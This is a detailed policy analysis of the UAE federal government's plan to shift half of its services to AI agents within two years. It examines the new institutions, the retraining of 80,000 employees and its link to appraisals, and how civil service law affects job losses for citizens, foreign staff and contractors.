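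Before June, a ministry could support the 50 per cent target without naming a procedure it would change, but by September it had to have picked one and said how it would work. The published criteria for choosing a procedure included the expected effect on cost, service quality and customer satisfaction, but not how many employees would need other work afterwards.

### The two 75 per cent pledges

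Later in June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each promised to convert 75 per cent of their operations, services and specialised functions to AI agents within two years, Middle East AI News reported in *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Al Gergawi, who heads the ministry, and Sheikh Mansour, who chairs the court, also run the government-wide project. Because they have set a higher target for their own institutions, it is awkward for other ministers to object to a target of half.

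The figure is a poor guide to what other ministries can do. Both bodies mainly do office work, such as preparing papers, coordinating policy and following up decisions, and don't employ thousands of teachers or nurses. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs also had a head start. Al Gergawi said in May that it was already running about 140 AI assistants on a platform called GovAI.

The ministry plans to assess how ready each area is, then build employees' skills, run pilots and finally launch specialised agents in full. Al Gergawi also announced a prize of Dh1 million (about $272,000) for the three best agents developed inside the ministry, according to Gulf News' *New Dh1m award to recognise the three most impactful AI assistants*, and the Presidential Court planned a similar one. By September the wider project included internal competitions for federal employees to develop solutions.

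Prizes like these make sense because an employee who handles supplier invoices every day knows better than a consultant where they go wrong. But the best agent might do most of a colleague's job, or the employee's own. Employees would be more willing to build such an agent if they first had a clear promise about what would happen to the people whose work it takes over.

### The federal authority for AI and data

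On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed announced a new federal authority for AI and data, which is the nearest thing to a merger that the programme has produced. It takes over the functions of three bodies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*:

- the government's AI office, which also dealt with the digital economy and remote work
- the part of the telecoms regulator (the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority, or TDRA) that handled digital government
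- the UAE Data Office.

Al Olama chairs the new authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet.

The merger is smaller than the list suggests. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) that the Data Office never became fully operational and that TDRA continues as the telecoms regulator. That leaves the AI office, which already worked for Al Olama, and TDRA's digital government sector. Employees in that sector probably have the most at stake, since they are getting a new employer and a new chairman.

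Neither the official English text nor the Arabic announcement in Al Bayan mentions employees, so it is unclear whether everyone will transfer, whether they will keep their grade and pay, and whether the authority will need all of them. The English text mentions only a transfer of functions, while the Arabic one says "functions and resources" (*al-ikhtisasat wal-mawarid*) will move to the authority. Resources could include employees as well as budgets and computer systems, and it would be strange to move the work without the people who know how to do it.

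Some duties could also go to either body. Morgan Lewis points out that TDRA has been the main federal overseer of the "internet of things" (devices such as connected meters and sensors), and that it is unclear from the announcement whether this work will move. An official who does this work could stay at TDRA, move to the new authority or find the job split between the two.

For other ministries, the authority is an additional supervisor. It will set standards for data, AI and government services and make sure federal entities comply. It will also oversee the design of digital services, which overlaps with bin Taliah's services track. During the project, Al Olama can deal with some of the overlap himself, because he leads both the authority and the technology track. The authority will presumably outlast the two-year project, so it may matter more to ministries in the long run than the committee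 does.

### The November strategy and FedAI

The Cabinet approved a full strategy for the project on 25 November, seven months into the two years. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives its main targets:

- move 50 per cent of operations, services and procedures to models "supported by Agentic AI"
- train 80,000 federal employees
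- cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least 50 per cent
- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent
- run at least 90 per cent of agentic AI systems within secure government infrastructure.

None of these is a target for the number of posts or the pay bill, and shorter waits do not necessarily mean less work for staff.

The November strategy looks more cautious about speed than the May speech. The May target was to make complex decisions ten times as fast, which means cutting the time they take by 90 per cent. The November target is to cut the time taken by operations and strategies by at least 50 per cent, which would at least double their speed. The targets cover different work, so the government has not necessarily retreated, but a ministry might reach the 50 per cent target across much of its work.

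FedAI, which the Cabinet approved at the same meeting, gives government entities a shared platform for building agents. They get access through a single National AI Gateway, develop agents in a common environment and share the ones that work. Without the platform, each ministry would have to buy its own models, arrange its own security and write its own software. The government expects FedAI to lower development costs and speed up delivery.

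Sharing agents through FedAI could affect more posts than any single ministry's agent would. If the Ministry of Finance builds a good invoice agent for itself, a few of its clerks have less to do. If the other 58 federal bodies then adopt it, accounts offices across the government could lose the same kind of work at about the same time, and a clerk who hoped to move to another ministry would find fewer openings. Entities may also need fewer people to run separate AI systems, though they will still need some for the slow work of connecting old databases to the platform.

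Entities chose and planned their first projects between June and September, before the Cabinet had approved either the strategy or the platform. Some teams may have to rework their plans, though many probably knew FedAI was coming, since officials were already discussing it by September.

Ministries have a second deadline. Sheikh Mohammed told all federal entities to connect their services to Mira, the personal assistant for the public, on timetables approved by the Cabinet. In a post reproduced by Al Bayan, he said he had approved the new form of services in the presence of the 1,000 most important officials in the federal government.

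### New structures and announced cuts

Most of these changes give existing staff new duties or new supervisors. The table separates them from changes that could abolish a post directly.

| Change | Kind of change | Announced effect on posts |
|---|---|---|
| National Committee and five tracks | New supervision | None |
| Team in each federal entity | New duty for senior managers | None |
| Projects from the 90-day exercise | Redesigned procedures | None |
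| AI and data authority | Merger of functions from three bodies | "Resources" move, with no mention of employees |
| FedAI | Shared technical platform | None |
| Teams for Mira | New project work | None |

The 2026 transfers of schools and customs inspection to federal bodies are separate from the project, so comparisons of federal headcount before and after the project need to exclude them.

The law on government personnel may change. On 1 July Sheikh Mansour's council discussed proposed amendments on "government human resources", but the report of the meeting has no details. The amendments could cover anything from annual leave to the rules for ending a contract, and nothing in the report connects them to AI.

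The lack of announced cuts is fairly good evidence that the government had no general redundancy plan ready to carry out in 2026. It is weaker evidence about what will happen to jobs in 2028, because a ministry normally redesigns a procedure before working out how many people it needs, and in September most of the projects had not yet started.

### Whether readiness matters more than computing power

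Some observers think the plan's success depends more on how well ministries reorganise than on computing power. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that the computing foundation was "largely in place" and that the "real determinant of success" would be readiness in data and processes.

At the May retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister, said that success relies on strong leadership, organisational readiness and speed of execution, according to Dubai Media Office. He was drawing on the experience of ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company he also runs, and the official account does not report him comparing these factors with computing power. In June, Shamsa Al Falasi of the Presidential Court said that meaningful change does not begin with technology alone but with how people think and make decisions. She was not dismissing technology, since she used the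 same event to present the Court's own AI infrastructure and its secure platform, Diwan GPT.

A fourth version comes from Al Bayan, which wrote in September that the UAE puts training first because it realises that success depends on employees' ability to understand the tools, use them and manage the results. This is the newspaper's explanation, which it does not attribute to an official, though readers could mistake it for government policy.

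Ranjan is probably right about routine services. An agent that checks work permits needs the company's current licence, and a faster computer won't help if the licensing database is six months out of date. The government seems to see the problem similarly. In April the Cabinet approved policies on digital records and data sharing along with the target, and the project's first phase consisted largely of training and surveying what ministries do.

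In the same article, Mohamed Roushdy of Reem Finance was more concerned about computing power. He agreed that old, fragmented systems and uneven data could slow progress, but said a shortage of "sovereign" AI computing, meaning capacity under national control, could too, especially for sensitive work. The November target of keeping 90 per cent of agentic systems within secure government infrastructure gives his concern more weight, because ministries can't simply rent the cheapest capacity. FedAI partly addresses this concern.

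ADNOC is an example of how widely one large organisation can adopt agents. Al Jaber said it had more than 115 agents in functions such as personnel, finance and procurement, and that 20,000 employees had learned to build agents for their own jobs. About 3,000 of those agents were in active use, or one for every seven people trained. He also reported that use had reached 80 per cent over the previous 90 days. These figures measure adoption, not time saved or better decisions. ADNOC's management can also order a change across the whole company, while a federal service may need three ministries to agree on who owns a record.

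If redesigning procedures is the hard part, experienced employees will be valuable for the next two years. A clerk who has handled permits since 2010 knows why a particular step exists and that companies in one free zone always send the wrong certificate. A team that redesigns the process without her will probably learn these things from complaints. Once the agent's instructions contain what she knows, she may have less bargaining power.

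### What an appraisal based on speed rewards

A fixed deadline helps because large organisations can otherwise run pilots for years without changing how they work, and a minister without one will usually find something more urgent to do. Public pledges also make it harder for a ministry to drop out quietly. Middle East AI News credits the government with bringing accountability and competition into the programme. The government went from an announcement in April to a list of projects in September, which is fast by the standards of most governments.

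But judging directors on speed can reward the wrong choice. Suppose two directors general each have a permit that takes ten steps. One adds an agent to perform all ten and, after three months, reports that the service has been converted. The other discovers that four of the steps repeat checks another ministry has already made, spends a year negotiating access to its records, and then gives an agent the remaining six. The second permit is better for applicants and staff, but the director who automated all ten steps looks much better at the first appraisal.

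Counting services creates a similar problem with work that nobody needs. Suppose a ministry has converted five of its ten services, then realises that one of the five issues a pointless certificate. If it abolishes that service, it will have converted four out of nine, or 44 per cent, and will fall below the target. If it had abolished the service before converting any, it would have had fewer to convert. The Cabinet clearly wants ministries to simplify procedures, since it adopted a code for government services and "Zero Bureaucracy" at the same April meeting. But an appraisal that counts conversions could make ministries slower to simplify once the agents are running.

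At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved a guide for digital projects that stresses feasibility studies, pilots and avoiding duplication, all of which take time. Ranjan wants ministries to decide in advance which decisions agents may make alone, which need human review and which only people should make. He also wants them to keep auditing the agents after launch, particularly for bias, because the UAE's population is so varied in language and culture. Leaders short of time will be tempted to put off the preparatory work until after launch, when some applicants may already have been wrongly refused.

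Ministries could correct for some of this by measuring staff time, errors and complaints before an agent starts and again six months later. The strategy's targets for time and accuracy give ministers a reason to collect some of these figures. Staff time is the figure most likely to be missing, since no announced target depends on it.

Under the April criteria, leaders get no direct credit for cutting posts. Cutting too early could hurt them, because they need people to explain the old procedures, test the agents and handle the cases that go wrong. A minister who converted half of the ministry's services by April 2028 would meet the target whether the ministry had kept every employee or had stopped filling vacancies two years earlier.

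## Retraining 80,000 employees and tying it to promotion

The government plans to train all its roughly 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents, and Al Gergawi has said the training will count towards promotion. By early December 2026, the government had approved the programme, signed up a university and nine technology companies, and begun preparing trainers. It does not appear to have published rules on how much the training counts in an appraisal or what happens to employees who fail it.

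### What employees will learn

The programme the Cabinet approved on 18 May divides employees into five categories, from leaders to future trainers. According to Dubai Media Office, a digital platform will use agentic AI to give each employee a learning path suited to their role and current ability. A tax auditor might practise finding mismatched invoices, while a school registrar practises checking transfer papers. Ata reported that the government was still developing the platform in late November.

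The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence was the first to join. Zawya reports that employees in its courses build, manage and deploy agents for real government work. The courses also cover responsible use of AI, and senior leaders get separate courses. This goes further than the April announcement, which promised training in generative AI.

The nine companies that joined in November are Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They will run training programmes, labs and workshops. Several also sell AI to the government. Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud, for example, are partners in FedAI, and Inception42 is installing agents in federal entities. Their instructors will know the tools that employees are likely to use, but they have little reason to tell employees when simpler software, such as a spreadsheet,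 would be enough.

| Detail | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Course length | 60 hours over three months for trainers, apparently unpublished for everyone else |
| Content | Published in outline |
| Test or pass mark | Apparently unpublished |
| Cost | Apparently unpublished |
| Number trained so far | No total, but 250 people started the trainers' course in September |

The number of employees with some AI training must be well above 250. The government already had an AI programme, whose sixth class graduated at the May retreat, and 600 employees of the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs attended a workshop in June, Emarat Al Youm reported. But an employee who has attended a workshop may not be able to check an agent's work.

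### One trainer for every 80 employees

The government intends to reach most staff through their own colleagues. FAHR's *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a plan to prepare 1,000 Emirati trainers from 50 federal entities, in four groups of 250. They learn to design and build agents, find uses for them in their own entities, teach others, and manage change. The training takes 60 hours over three months, or a little under five hours a week, so most trainees could presumably keep doing their normal jobs.

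If the four groups train one after another, the last will finish around September 2027, about seven months before the two years end. The first trainers can start teaching much sooner, and the teaching looks manageable. Each trainer would teach about 79 colleagues. With four classes of 20, a trainer would need one working week to deliver a ten-hour course and six weeks to deliver a 60-hour course.

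Employees' time in class is the larger cost. If all 80,000 took a 60-hour course, they would spend 4.8 million hours in class, equal to about 2,700 full-time posts for a year. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day. At that rate, an employee would need about 190 working days to save the 60 hours spent on the course. Agents may save far more time than Copilot did, and ordinary staff will probably get a shorter course than the trainers. A ten-hour course would take up the equivalent of about 440 posts for a year.

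A short course would be a poor fit for the programme's stated aim of producing experts. Al Bayan wrote in its Arabic report on the trainers that the 80,000 would become "experts" in using agentic AI, and Al Gergawi used the same word in May when he compared their future output to that of 800,000 people. In its English text on the trainers, FAHR promises only the "knowledge and the skills" to use agentic AI effectively, which is a more realistic goal for most employees. A nurse, for example, needs to know when to distrust an agent's summary of a patient's file, but doesn't need to build the agent.

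Trainers are probably unevenly spread too. The 1,000 trainers average 20 for each of the 50 entities, but the Ministry of Education has a far larger staff than most authorities and would need many more. The federal government has 59 bodies, so nine of them may have to rely on the companies, the university or the platform.

The first group of trainers comes from 12 sectors, including education, health, and security and justice, so the programme seems to reach at least some employees of the police or border authorities, although they could all be office staff.

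Timing may be a bigger problem than the number of trainers. Under a training system that FAHR introduced in September 2025, 70 per cent of learning should happen on the job, 20 per cent through colleagues and 10 per cent through formal courses (FAHR, 2025). Employees can't practise on the job with an agent that their ministry hasn't installed. The Cabinet approved FedAI only in November 2026, so many employees who take an early course may wait months to use what they learned.

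### How a course could count towards promotion

In May, Aletihad reported Al Gergawi's plan for training "directly linked to promotions, appointments, and performance evaluation". FAHR had already told ministries in *Circular No. (09) of 2025* that its new training system was "directly integrated" with performance management. Al Gergawi's remark was new because it applied the link to agentic AI and mentioned promotions and appointments.

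The details would have to fit into Injazati (Arabic for "my achievements"), the appraisal system for federal employees since January 2026. Under FAHR's *Injazati System* (2025), an employee and a manager agree on three to five objectives a year, each with two to five measures. The manager also marks the employee's behaviour under six headings, including "Self-Development & Future Skills Readiness".

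A course on agents could count in either part. The difference matters a great deal to the employee, as one can work out from FAHR's *Performance Management System "Injazati" Procedures Guide for Federal Government Employees* (2026). One objective can make up between 10 and 40 per cent of the objectives score. For behaviour, the manager gives 100 per cent to a proficient employee, 85 to a partly proficient one and 65 to one who is not proficient, then averages the six marks. For a clerk in grades 4 to 7, behaviour makes up 40 per cent of the total, so the worst possible mark for future skills costs:

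**(100 − 65) ÷ 6 × 0.40 = 2.3 points**

The table gives the same calculation for other grades and compares the results with what an employee loses by doing none of the training when training is a separate objective.

| Staff | Objectives / behaviour | Points lost for the lowest mark in future skills | Points lost if training is an objective and the employee does none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 80% / 20% | 1.2 | 8 to 32 |
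| Managers, experts and specialists | 70% / 30% | 1.8 | 7 to 28 |
| Technical and administrative staff, grades 4 to 7 | 60% / 40% | 2.3 | 6 to 24 |

How much the same course counts towards an employee's annual result could therefore vary from minor to substantial, depending on the ministry's managers. Support staff in grades 8 to 14 have a simpler appraisal based on their duties. Entities outside the main personnel law write their own rules on similar principles.

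Passing the course isn't enough to earn a promotion. Promotion to a higher grade requires an overall score above 100 per cent, so an employee has to exceed a target, and completing a course only meets one. In an example from FAHR's guide, an official with a target of ten software tools delivers 12 and scores 120 per cent. A manager who wants to reward AI skills has a reason to count something similar, such as the number of agents an employee builds. That could leave an office with many more agents than it needs.

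An entity can also normally score no more than 20 per cent of its employees above 100 per cent, or 30 per cent if its head raises the limits, and promotions depend on its budget. When nearly everyone has completed the course, it won't help one candidate beat another, though missing it could still count against someone.

Employees agree their objectives between January and March, so they had already set those for 2026 when Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan. They and their managers can change objectives during the year, but 2027 is the first year in which they can include agents from the start. Entities will settle the 2027 results between January and March 2028, just before the plan's two years end.

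### Whether FAHR has issued rules for AI training

FAHR does not appear to have published rules that give agentic AI training a specific weight. The appraisal system and the guide don't mention the training, but FAHR issued both before the Cabinet approved the programme, so their silence is only weak evidence about FAHR's intentions.

The rules give FAHR an easy way to tie retraining to promotion. Article 7 allows it to take "national initiatives" into account and to issue guidelines on the percentages and weightings for employees who have contributed positively to them. FAHR could give extra credit to the 1,000 trainers or to a clerk who helped redesign a permit. The clause rewards contributions, so it fits Al Gergawi's remark about promotions better than it would fit a penalty for failing a test.

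His reference to appointments is harder to interpret. An entity might ask applicants to show that they can use agents, or require the training before an employee moves into a new post. It could also include the training in a new employee's probation, since the rules already require an appraisal when probation ends.

### What failing could cost an employee

Without a rule specific to the course, the general appraisal rules would presumably apply. Under those rules, an employee who meets every other target can't get the lowest rating, "unacceptable", just by failing the training, because that rating is for scores below 65. Even if her manager gave the training the largest possible weight, she scored nothing for it, and she also got the lowest mark for future skills, she would end the year with about 74 points as a clerk, 70 as a specialist or 67 as a leader.

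All three would be rated "below expectations". They would lose the year's bonus and any promotion but keep the regular allowance, which depends on the salary scale and the rating. An experienced records clerk who is good at her job but struggles with the software is more likely to face this than dismissal.

An employee who also misses other targets could fall below 65, and a leader could do so by missing them only slightly. The entity must then issue a written warning, draw up an improvement plan with the manager and allow three months. If the employee doesn't improve, it issues a final warning and allows three more months. After that it may dismiss the employee for incompetence, and the employee can file a grievance. These steps apply to any poor performer, but a ministry could use them against someone who can't or won't work with agents.

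### ADNOC as the model

At the May retreat, Sultan Al Jaber presented ADNOC, the state oil company, as an example of large-scale training. Its 20,000 trained employees were using 3,000 agents of their own, and about 115 more agents were in use in shared functions, according to the Dubai Media Office.

The 115 probably matter more for jobs than the 3,000. An agent that processes invoices for the whole company can take over most of what several clerks do, while one that an engineer builds to summarise her own inspection reports saves her some time each week but doesn't replace her. The official account of Al Jaber's speech does not compare staff numbers in those functions before and after ADNOC introduced the agents, so it is unclear from that account whether the company cut posts, moved people or handled more work.

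If 80,000 federal employees built agents at ADNOC's rate, they would have 12,000 in use. Someone would have to remove duplicates, repair agents whose makers had changed jobs, and check that the agents follow the law. That would be new work for employees with technical skills, though FedAI's shared tools could reduce it.

### Whether training moves people into new jobs

The published courses mostly prepare employees to use agents in their current jobs. Moving a permit clerk into a different occupation usually takes longer and requires a job opening.

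Suppose 100 permit clerks complete the course, and their office then needs only 25 of them to handle unusual applications and check the agents' decisions. The other 75 now know how to work with agents, but their office has no posts for them. Some could fill vacancies elsewhere in the federal government, but 60 hours of AI training doesn't qualify them for jobs such as nursing.

The number of employees trained and their satisfaction scores don't measure whether they find new roles. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings, purchasing and technology for the federal government, offered government employees 21 AI training sessions in the autumn of 2024. More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered, and participants reported average satisfaction of 92 per cent, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). That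 is a good result for talks and workshops that appear to have been voluntary. But registration figures include people who didn't attend, and an employee can enjoy a session without having moved to a new role a year later.

The UAE could learn much more from its programme at little cost. It can't train 80,000 people at once, so some offices will have to wait. FAHR could choose at random which of several similar offices go first. A year later, before the rest had taken the course, it could compare how many people in each group had changed roles, been promoted or left. If ministries instead send their keenest employees first, those people may get better jobs because they were keen, and the course will look more useful than it was.

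The 1,000 trainers have the clearest new role so far, though it may be temporary. If each taught a 60-hour course to four classes, together they would teach for 240,000 hours, equal to about 133 full-time posts for a year. Most would then need to return to their old jobs or find another use for what they had learned.

### Dubai's separate plan for appraising staff with AI

Dubai's government has its own training and appraisal rules. Its *AI+* programme aims to train 50,000 Dubai government employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches 'AI+' to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce*.

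In an Al Bayan article of 23 November 2026, Abdullah Al Falasi, director general of Dubai's human resources department, said that using AI to appraise government employees was still under study. He said his department had reopened its appraisal system for study after two years of work on it. The department wanted to see whether AI could measure productivity and record achievements more accurately, which might reduce disagreements between employees and their managers. The article's headline was less cautious, announcing that AI appraises the performance of Dubai government employees.

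Al Falasi also said employees would keep the right to appeal decisions, whether an official or an AI system made them. He mentioned trials in which AI compares job candidates, and insisted that people must remain part of the selection.

Better records could help an employee whose manager has forgotten work she did months earlier. They would be less useful for work that leaves few traces, such as calming an angry applicant or teaching a new colleague. Agents also make work harder to measure. If an agent processes 300 permits and a clerk corrects four of them, a system that counts permits might give her credit for 300, for four or for none. Someone has to decide what her job now is before the system can rate her fairly. Dubai officials seem aware of the problem. Emarat Al Youm reported that job redesign was on the agenda of a forum the same department organised in June.

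Federal appraisals already use AI to a smaller extent. FAHR (2025) calls Injazati an "AI-powered" system. Employees can enter their own targets, choose from a bank of objectives or use AI-generated suggestions, according to FAHR's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The employee and manager still have to agree on the targets, and the manager rates the employee's behaviour.

### Whether foreign staff are included

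Ata describes the November partnerships as developing expertise among "Emirati federal government employees". This could give the impression that the programme leaves out foreigners.

The Arabic text is less clear. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026) says the partnerships will develop *al-kawadir al-wataniyya*, or "national cadres", which in government announcements usually means citizens. But it also says the programme will train more than 80,000 employees, and Sheikh Mansour used both descriptions in one sentence of his post on X. The two descriptions can't refer to exactly the same people if roughly a third of the federal workforce is still foreign.

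Other evidence suggests that the general programme is open to them. In May Sheikh Mohammed described the trainees as everyone from ministers to new joiners, and the university's agreement covers all job levels. The appraisal rules, which would give the training its value, set no limit by nationality. Abu Dhabi has been more explicit about its own programme, AiNative, which is for citizens, residents and government employees, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026).

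But Al Gergawi called the 1,000 trainers *muwatin*, which means "citizen", so a foreign employee could not become one, even if she understood agents better than anyone else in her ministry. If FAHR later gives trainers extra credit in appraisals, only Emiratis could earn it. Foreign employees may also have to wait longer for the November courses, because a ministry with limited places in a Microsoft workshop could reasonably read "national cadres" as an instruction to send citizens first.

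## Who could lose a job: citizens, foreign staff and the law

Foreigners in office jobs and people who work for outside contractors seem more likely to lose their jobs than Emirati civil servants. The law only partly explains the difference, because it lets a federal entity end almost anyone's employment with no more than three months' notice. Citizens are safer mainly because entities give them priority in hiring and because dismissing them would be politically damaging.

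### How many federal employees are citizens

FAHR's undated count puts the number of Emiratis at 57,109. That would be 71 per cent of a workforce of 80,000, though the two numbers may come from different years and cover different bodies. It is unclear how many citizens work for the federal government and the seven emirate governments combined.

Figures on hiring are better. *56% Emiratisation realised last year, states parliamentary report* (Abu Shehab, 2025) gives how many citizens and how many foreigners federal entities appointed in each of four years.

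| Year | Posts filled | Citizens | Foreigners | Citizens' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,902 | 961 | 941 | 51% |
| 2022 | 2,953 | 1,458 | 1,495 | 49% |
| 2023 | 3,638 | 1,910 | 1,728 | 53% |
| 2024 | 3,971 | 2,214 | 1,757 | 56% |

Under the civil service law, an entity may appoint a foreigner only when no citizen meets the requirements of the job. If entities followed this rule, they found no qualified citizen 5,921 times in four years. Abu Shehab points to shortages in education, health and engineering.

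Much of that work is hard to hand to an agent, and a ministry that no longer needs an Emirati permit clerk can't use him to replace a foreign physics teacher. Foreign staff as a group may therefore be less likely to lose their jobs than their legal position suggests. A foreign accountant or HR officer is at much greater risk, because agents can do much of the work and citizens are available to do the rest.

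The published unemployment rate is a poor guide to how easily a dismissed citizen would find another job. It was 1.9 per cent in 2024, according to Gulf News' *UAE among world's lowest in unemployment*, but that covers a labour force of 9.4 million people, most of them foreigners who need a job or a sponsor to stay in the country. If, to use invented figures, 400,000 citizens were in the labour force and 10 per cent of them were unemployed, those 40,000 people would add only 0.4 percentage points to the national rate. The real rate for citizens could be well above or below 10 per cent.

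### State jobs as a share of the oil income

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives largely on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people. Its government can share that income with citizens by providing cheap electricity, housing or cash, or by offering them jobs. Jobs appeal to a government because they go only to the people it chooses to hire, and give them a career and some standing as well as money. But ministries may end up with more staff than they need, and citizens have little reason to take private jobs with longer hours and lower pay.

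*Labor Market Dynamics in the UAE* (2025), a study from Harvard University's Growth Lab, warns that Emiratis' limited role in the private industries expected to drive growth may make it harder for the country to build and keep knowledge, and may leave citizens less satisfied with their work. That is an argument against protecting every state job for its own sake, since someone who spends 20 years approving routine permits isn't learning much about those industries.

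Some federal pay rules suggest that government jobs are partly a way to share public money with citizens. Under FAHR's *Executive Regulations of Human Resources Law in the Federal Government* (2023), the Cabinet sets a minimum salary for citizens. A citizen with a relevant master's degree gets an extra AED 1,000 a month, and one with a doctorate AED 2,000, even if the job doesn't require the degree. The emirates use jobs in a similar way. In June 2026 the Ruler of Sharjah approved a plan for 3,000 government jobs for that emirate's citizens, according to TradeArabia's *Sharjah ruler approves new employment plan with 3,000 vacancies* (2026). His willingness to be publicly associated with the hiring suggests that he doesn't regard staff only as a cost.

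If a ministry dismissed 1,000 citizens, their families would probably see it as losing a benefit as well as a job. The news would also spread quickly in a citizen population of about 1.3 million, the figure Semafor used. The government would then have to find the dismissed citizens other work or support them another way, which would use up part of the saving. Foreigners who lose their jobs often have to leave the country, in which case the government does not have to support them. This reasoning follows from the theory; officials have not given it as a reason for keeping anyone.

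The theory fits Abu Dhabi better than it fits the federal government, because the oil belongs to the individual emirates. Abu Dhabi and Dubai together provide about 18 per cent of the 2026 federal budget. Federal tax revenue rose by 95 per cent in the 2022–2026 budget cycle, Gulf Today reported, citing the Federal National Council's findings. Taxes and fees now pay for a growing share of federal salaries, so the Ministry of Finance may be less willing to fund posts that have no work.

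### What the civil service law allows

The main law is *Federal Law by Decree No. (49) of 2022*, in force since January 2023. It covers civilian staff in federal entities, except any the Cabinet excludes. In September 2026, FAHR's *Human Resources Law in the Federal Government* page listed no amendments to it, though Sheikh Mansour's council had discussed changes to government personnel rules in July.

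The law lists 17 grounds for ending someone's employment, including resignation, retirement and a criminal conviction. Automation isn't one, but a ministry that wanted fewer staff after installing agents could use several of them.

| Ground | Whom it can affect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring of units or posts | Anyone | Notice, with full pay for the notice period |
| Replacement by a citizen | Foreigners | Notice, with full pay for the notice period |
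| Contract ended or not renewed | Anyone | Notice, as set out in the contract |
| Early retirement | Citizens | A Cabinet policy on who qualifies |
| Dismissal by the Cabinet | Anyone | A recommendation from the head of the entity |

Restructuring is the legal ground for dismissal that most closely fits replacement by AI agents. The article on restructuring in FAHR's regulations doesn't distinguish by nationality or require the ministry to offer the employee another post first. The Cabinet has to approve changes to a department or anything larger, but the head of the entity can approve smaller ones, so a minister could probably abolish a five-person payroll section without asking the Cabinet.

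The Federal National Council's finance committee noted that repeated restructuring in some sectors could harm stability and the build-up of expertise, Gulf Today reported. The committee was referring to the creation and reshaping of ministries, not AI, but a ministry that dismissed its permit clerks before properly testing the AI agent would run much the same risk.

Replacing a foreigner with a citizen doesn't reduce headcount by itself, but it can if agents have taken over the citizen's previous work. Suppose agents take over the work of 20 Emirati clerks at a ministry. The ministry moves the clerks into 20 office jobs that foreigners hold and gives the foreigners notice. It now has 20 fewer employees, and no citizen has lost a job.

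#### Contracts and notice

Citizens and foreigners have the same standard federal contract, which lasts for up to three years. It allows the employer to end the contract early if the work requires it, "without giving reasons". Each entity sets the notice period, up to three months, according to the employee's grade and the nature of the work.

If all 80,000 employees had three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 53,000 contracts would come up for renewal during the project's two years. Most renewals are probably routine, but a ministry that wanted to cut staff quietly would have many chances to do so by letting contracts expire.

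A foreign employee who leaves after at least a year of full-time work gets a lump sum: 21 days' basic pay for each of the first five years and 30 days' for each year after that. For someone with eight years of service, this comes to:

**(5 × 21) + (3 × 30) = 195 days, or six and a half months' basic pay**

A ministry that dismissed a foreign employee on a basic salary of AED 6,000 a month would pay a lump sum of AED 39,000. It would save that much in salary in less than seven months, so the payment isn't much of a deterrent to dismissal. Citizens come under the state pension system instead.

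#### Appeals

An employee who receives notice has five working days to complain to a grievance committee in her own entity. One of the entity's senior managers chairs the committee, which has two weeks to decide. If she loses, she has another five working days to go to the Objections Committee at FAHR, which should review her case within three weeks. Complaining to the first committee doesn't put the decision she is contesting on hold.

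She can go to court only after trying both committees, and only within 60 days of learning of the decision. The two appeals can take about 49 days. If a court counted the 60 days from when she received notice, she would have around 11 days left to find a lawyer and file a case. The wording leaves some room to argue that the count starts with the second committee's decision, which would give her much more time.

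Courts won't hear a challenge to a federal decree that ends someone's service. This matters mainly to under-secretaries and directors general, who are appointed by decree.

An employee who keeps her job but loses the interesting part of it has fewer options. She can complain about her workplace, but FAHR's rules bar her from objecting to her working hours, grade, salary or bonuses. Her employer may also move her to another post or government body, though the law protects her pay unless she asked to move or agrees to give it up.

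### How the workforce could shrink without dismissals

#### Vacancies

Federal entities had trouble filling posts well before the plan, so agents can't have been the reason. According to Abu Shehab's figures, entities filled 72 per cent of the posts created in 2023 and 64 per cent of those created in 2024, leaving 2,229 of the 2024 posts empty.

Ata, in *UAE federal vacancies set to rise to 7,842 in 2026*, links the 7,842 vacancies in the 2026 budget to a government restructuring that added seven new federal bodies. Members of the Federal National Council wanted the posts filled, especially by Emiratis. None of this suggests that the government is letting its workforce shrink. Better evidence of that would be a ministry deleting vacant posts from its 2027 budget because an AI agent now does the work.

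#### Early retirement

Under FAHR's regulations, a citizen can retire before the legal age at her own request or her employer's. Either way, the Cabinet must first have issued a policy proposed by the Ministry of Finance in coordination with FAHR. It is unclear whether ministries are using early retirement to make room for AI agents.

Early retirement would be a gentle way to cut posts, but the savings would be smaller than they looked in a ministry's accounts, because the pension authority would start paying a pension several years early once the ministry stopped paying the salary. The redesign also depends on experienced staff, who would be the most likely to accept the offer.

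#### Contracts that end

It's also unclear whether ministries have started letting more contracts expire. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because an entity only has to give the employee notice. FAHR's regulations require a confidential exit interview with anyone who resigns or chooses not to renew, but the requirement doesn't mention people whose employer chooses not to renew. Yearly figures for expired contracts, broken down by nationality and occupation, would reveal much more than a count of dismissals.

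Temporary staff are even easier to let go. Their contracts last less than a year, the employer can end them at any time with a month's notice, and the staff get no lump sum when they leave.

#### Contractors and typing offices

Federal entities may outsource some of their tasks under a guide approved by the Cabinet. The people who answer a ministry's phones may therefore work for a contractor. If they do, the civil service law doesn't protect them and they aren't counted in the federal headcount. If an AI agent takes over simple calls, the ministry can buy fewer hours from the contractor. It would then cut its operating costs, as the April plan intends, without affecting any civil servant's job.

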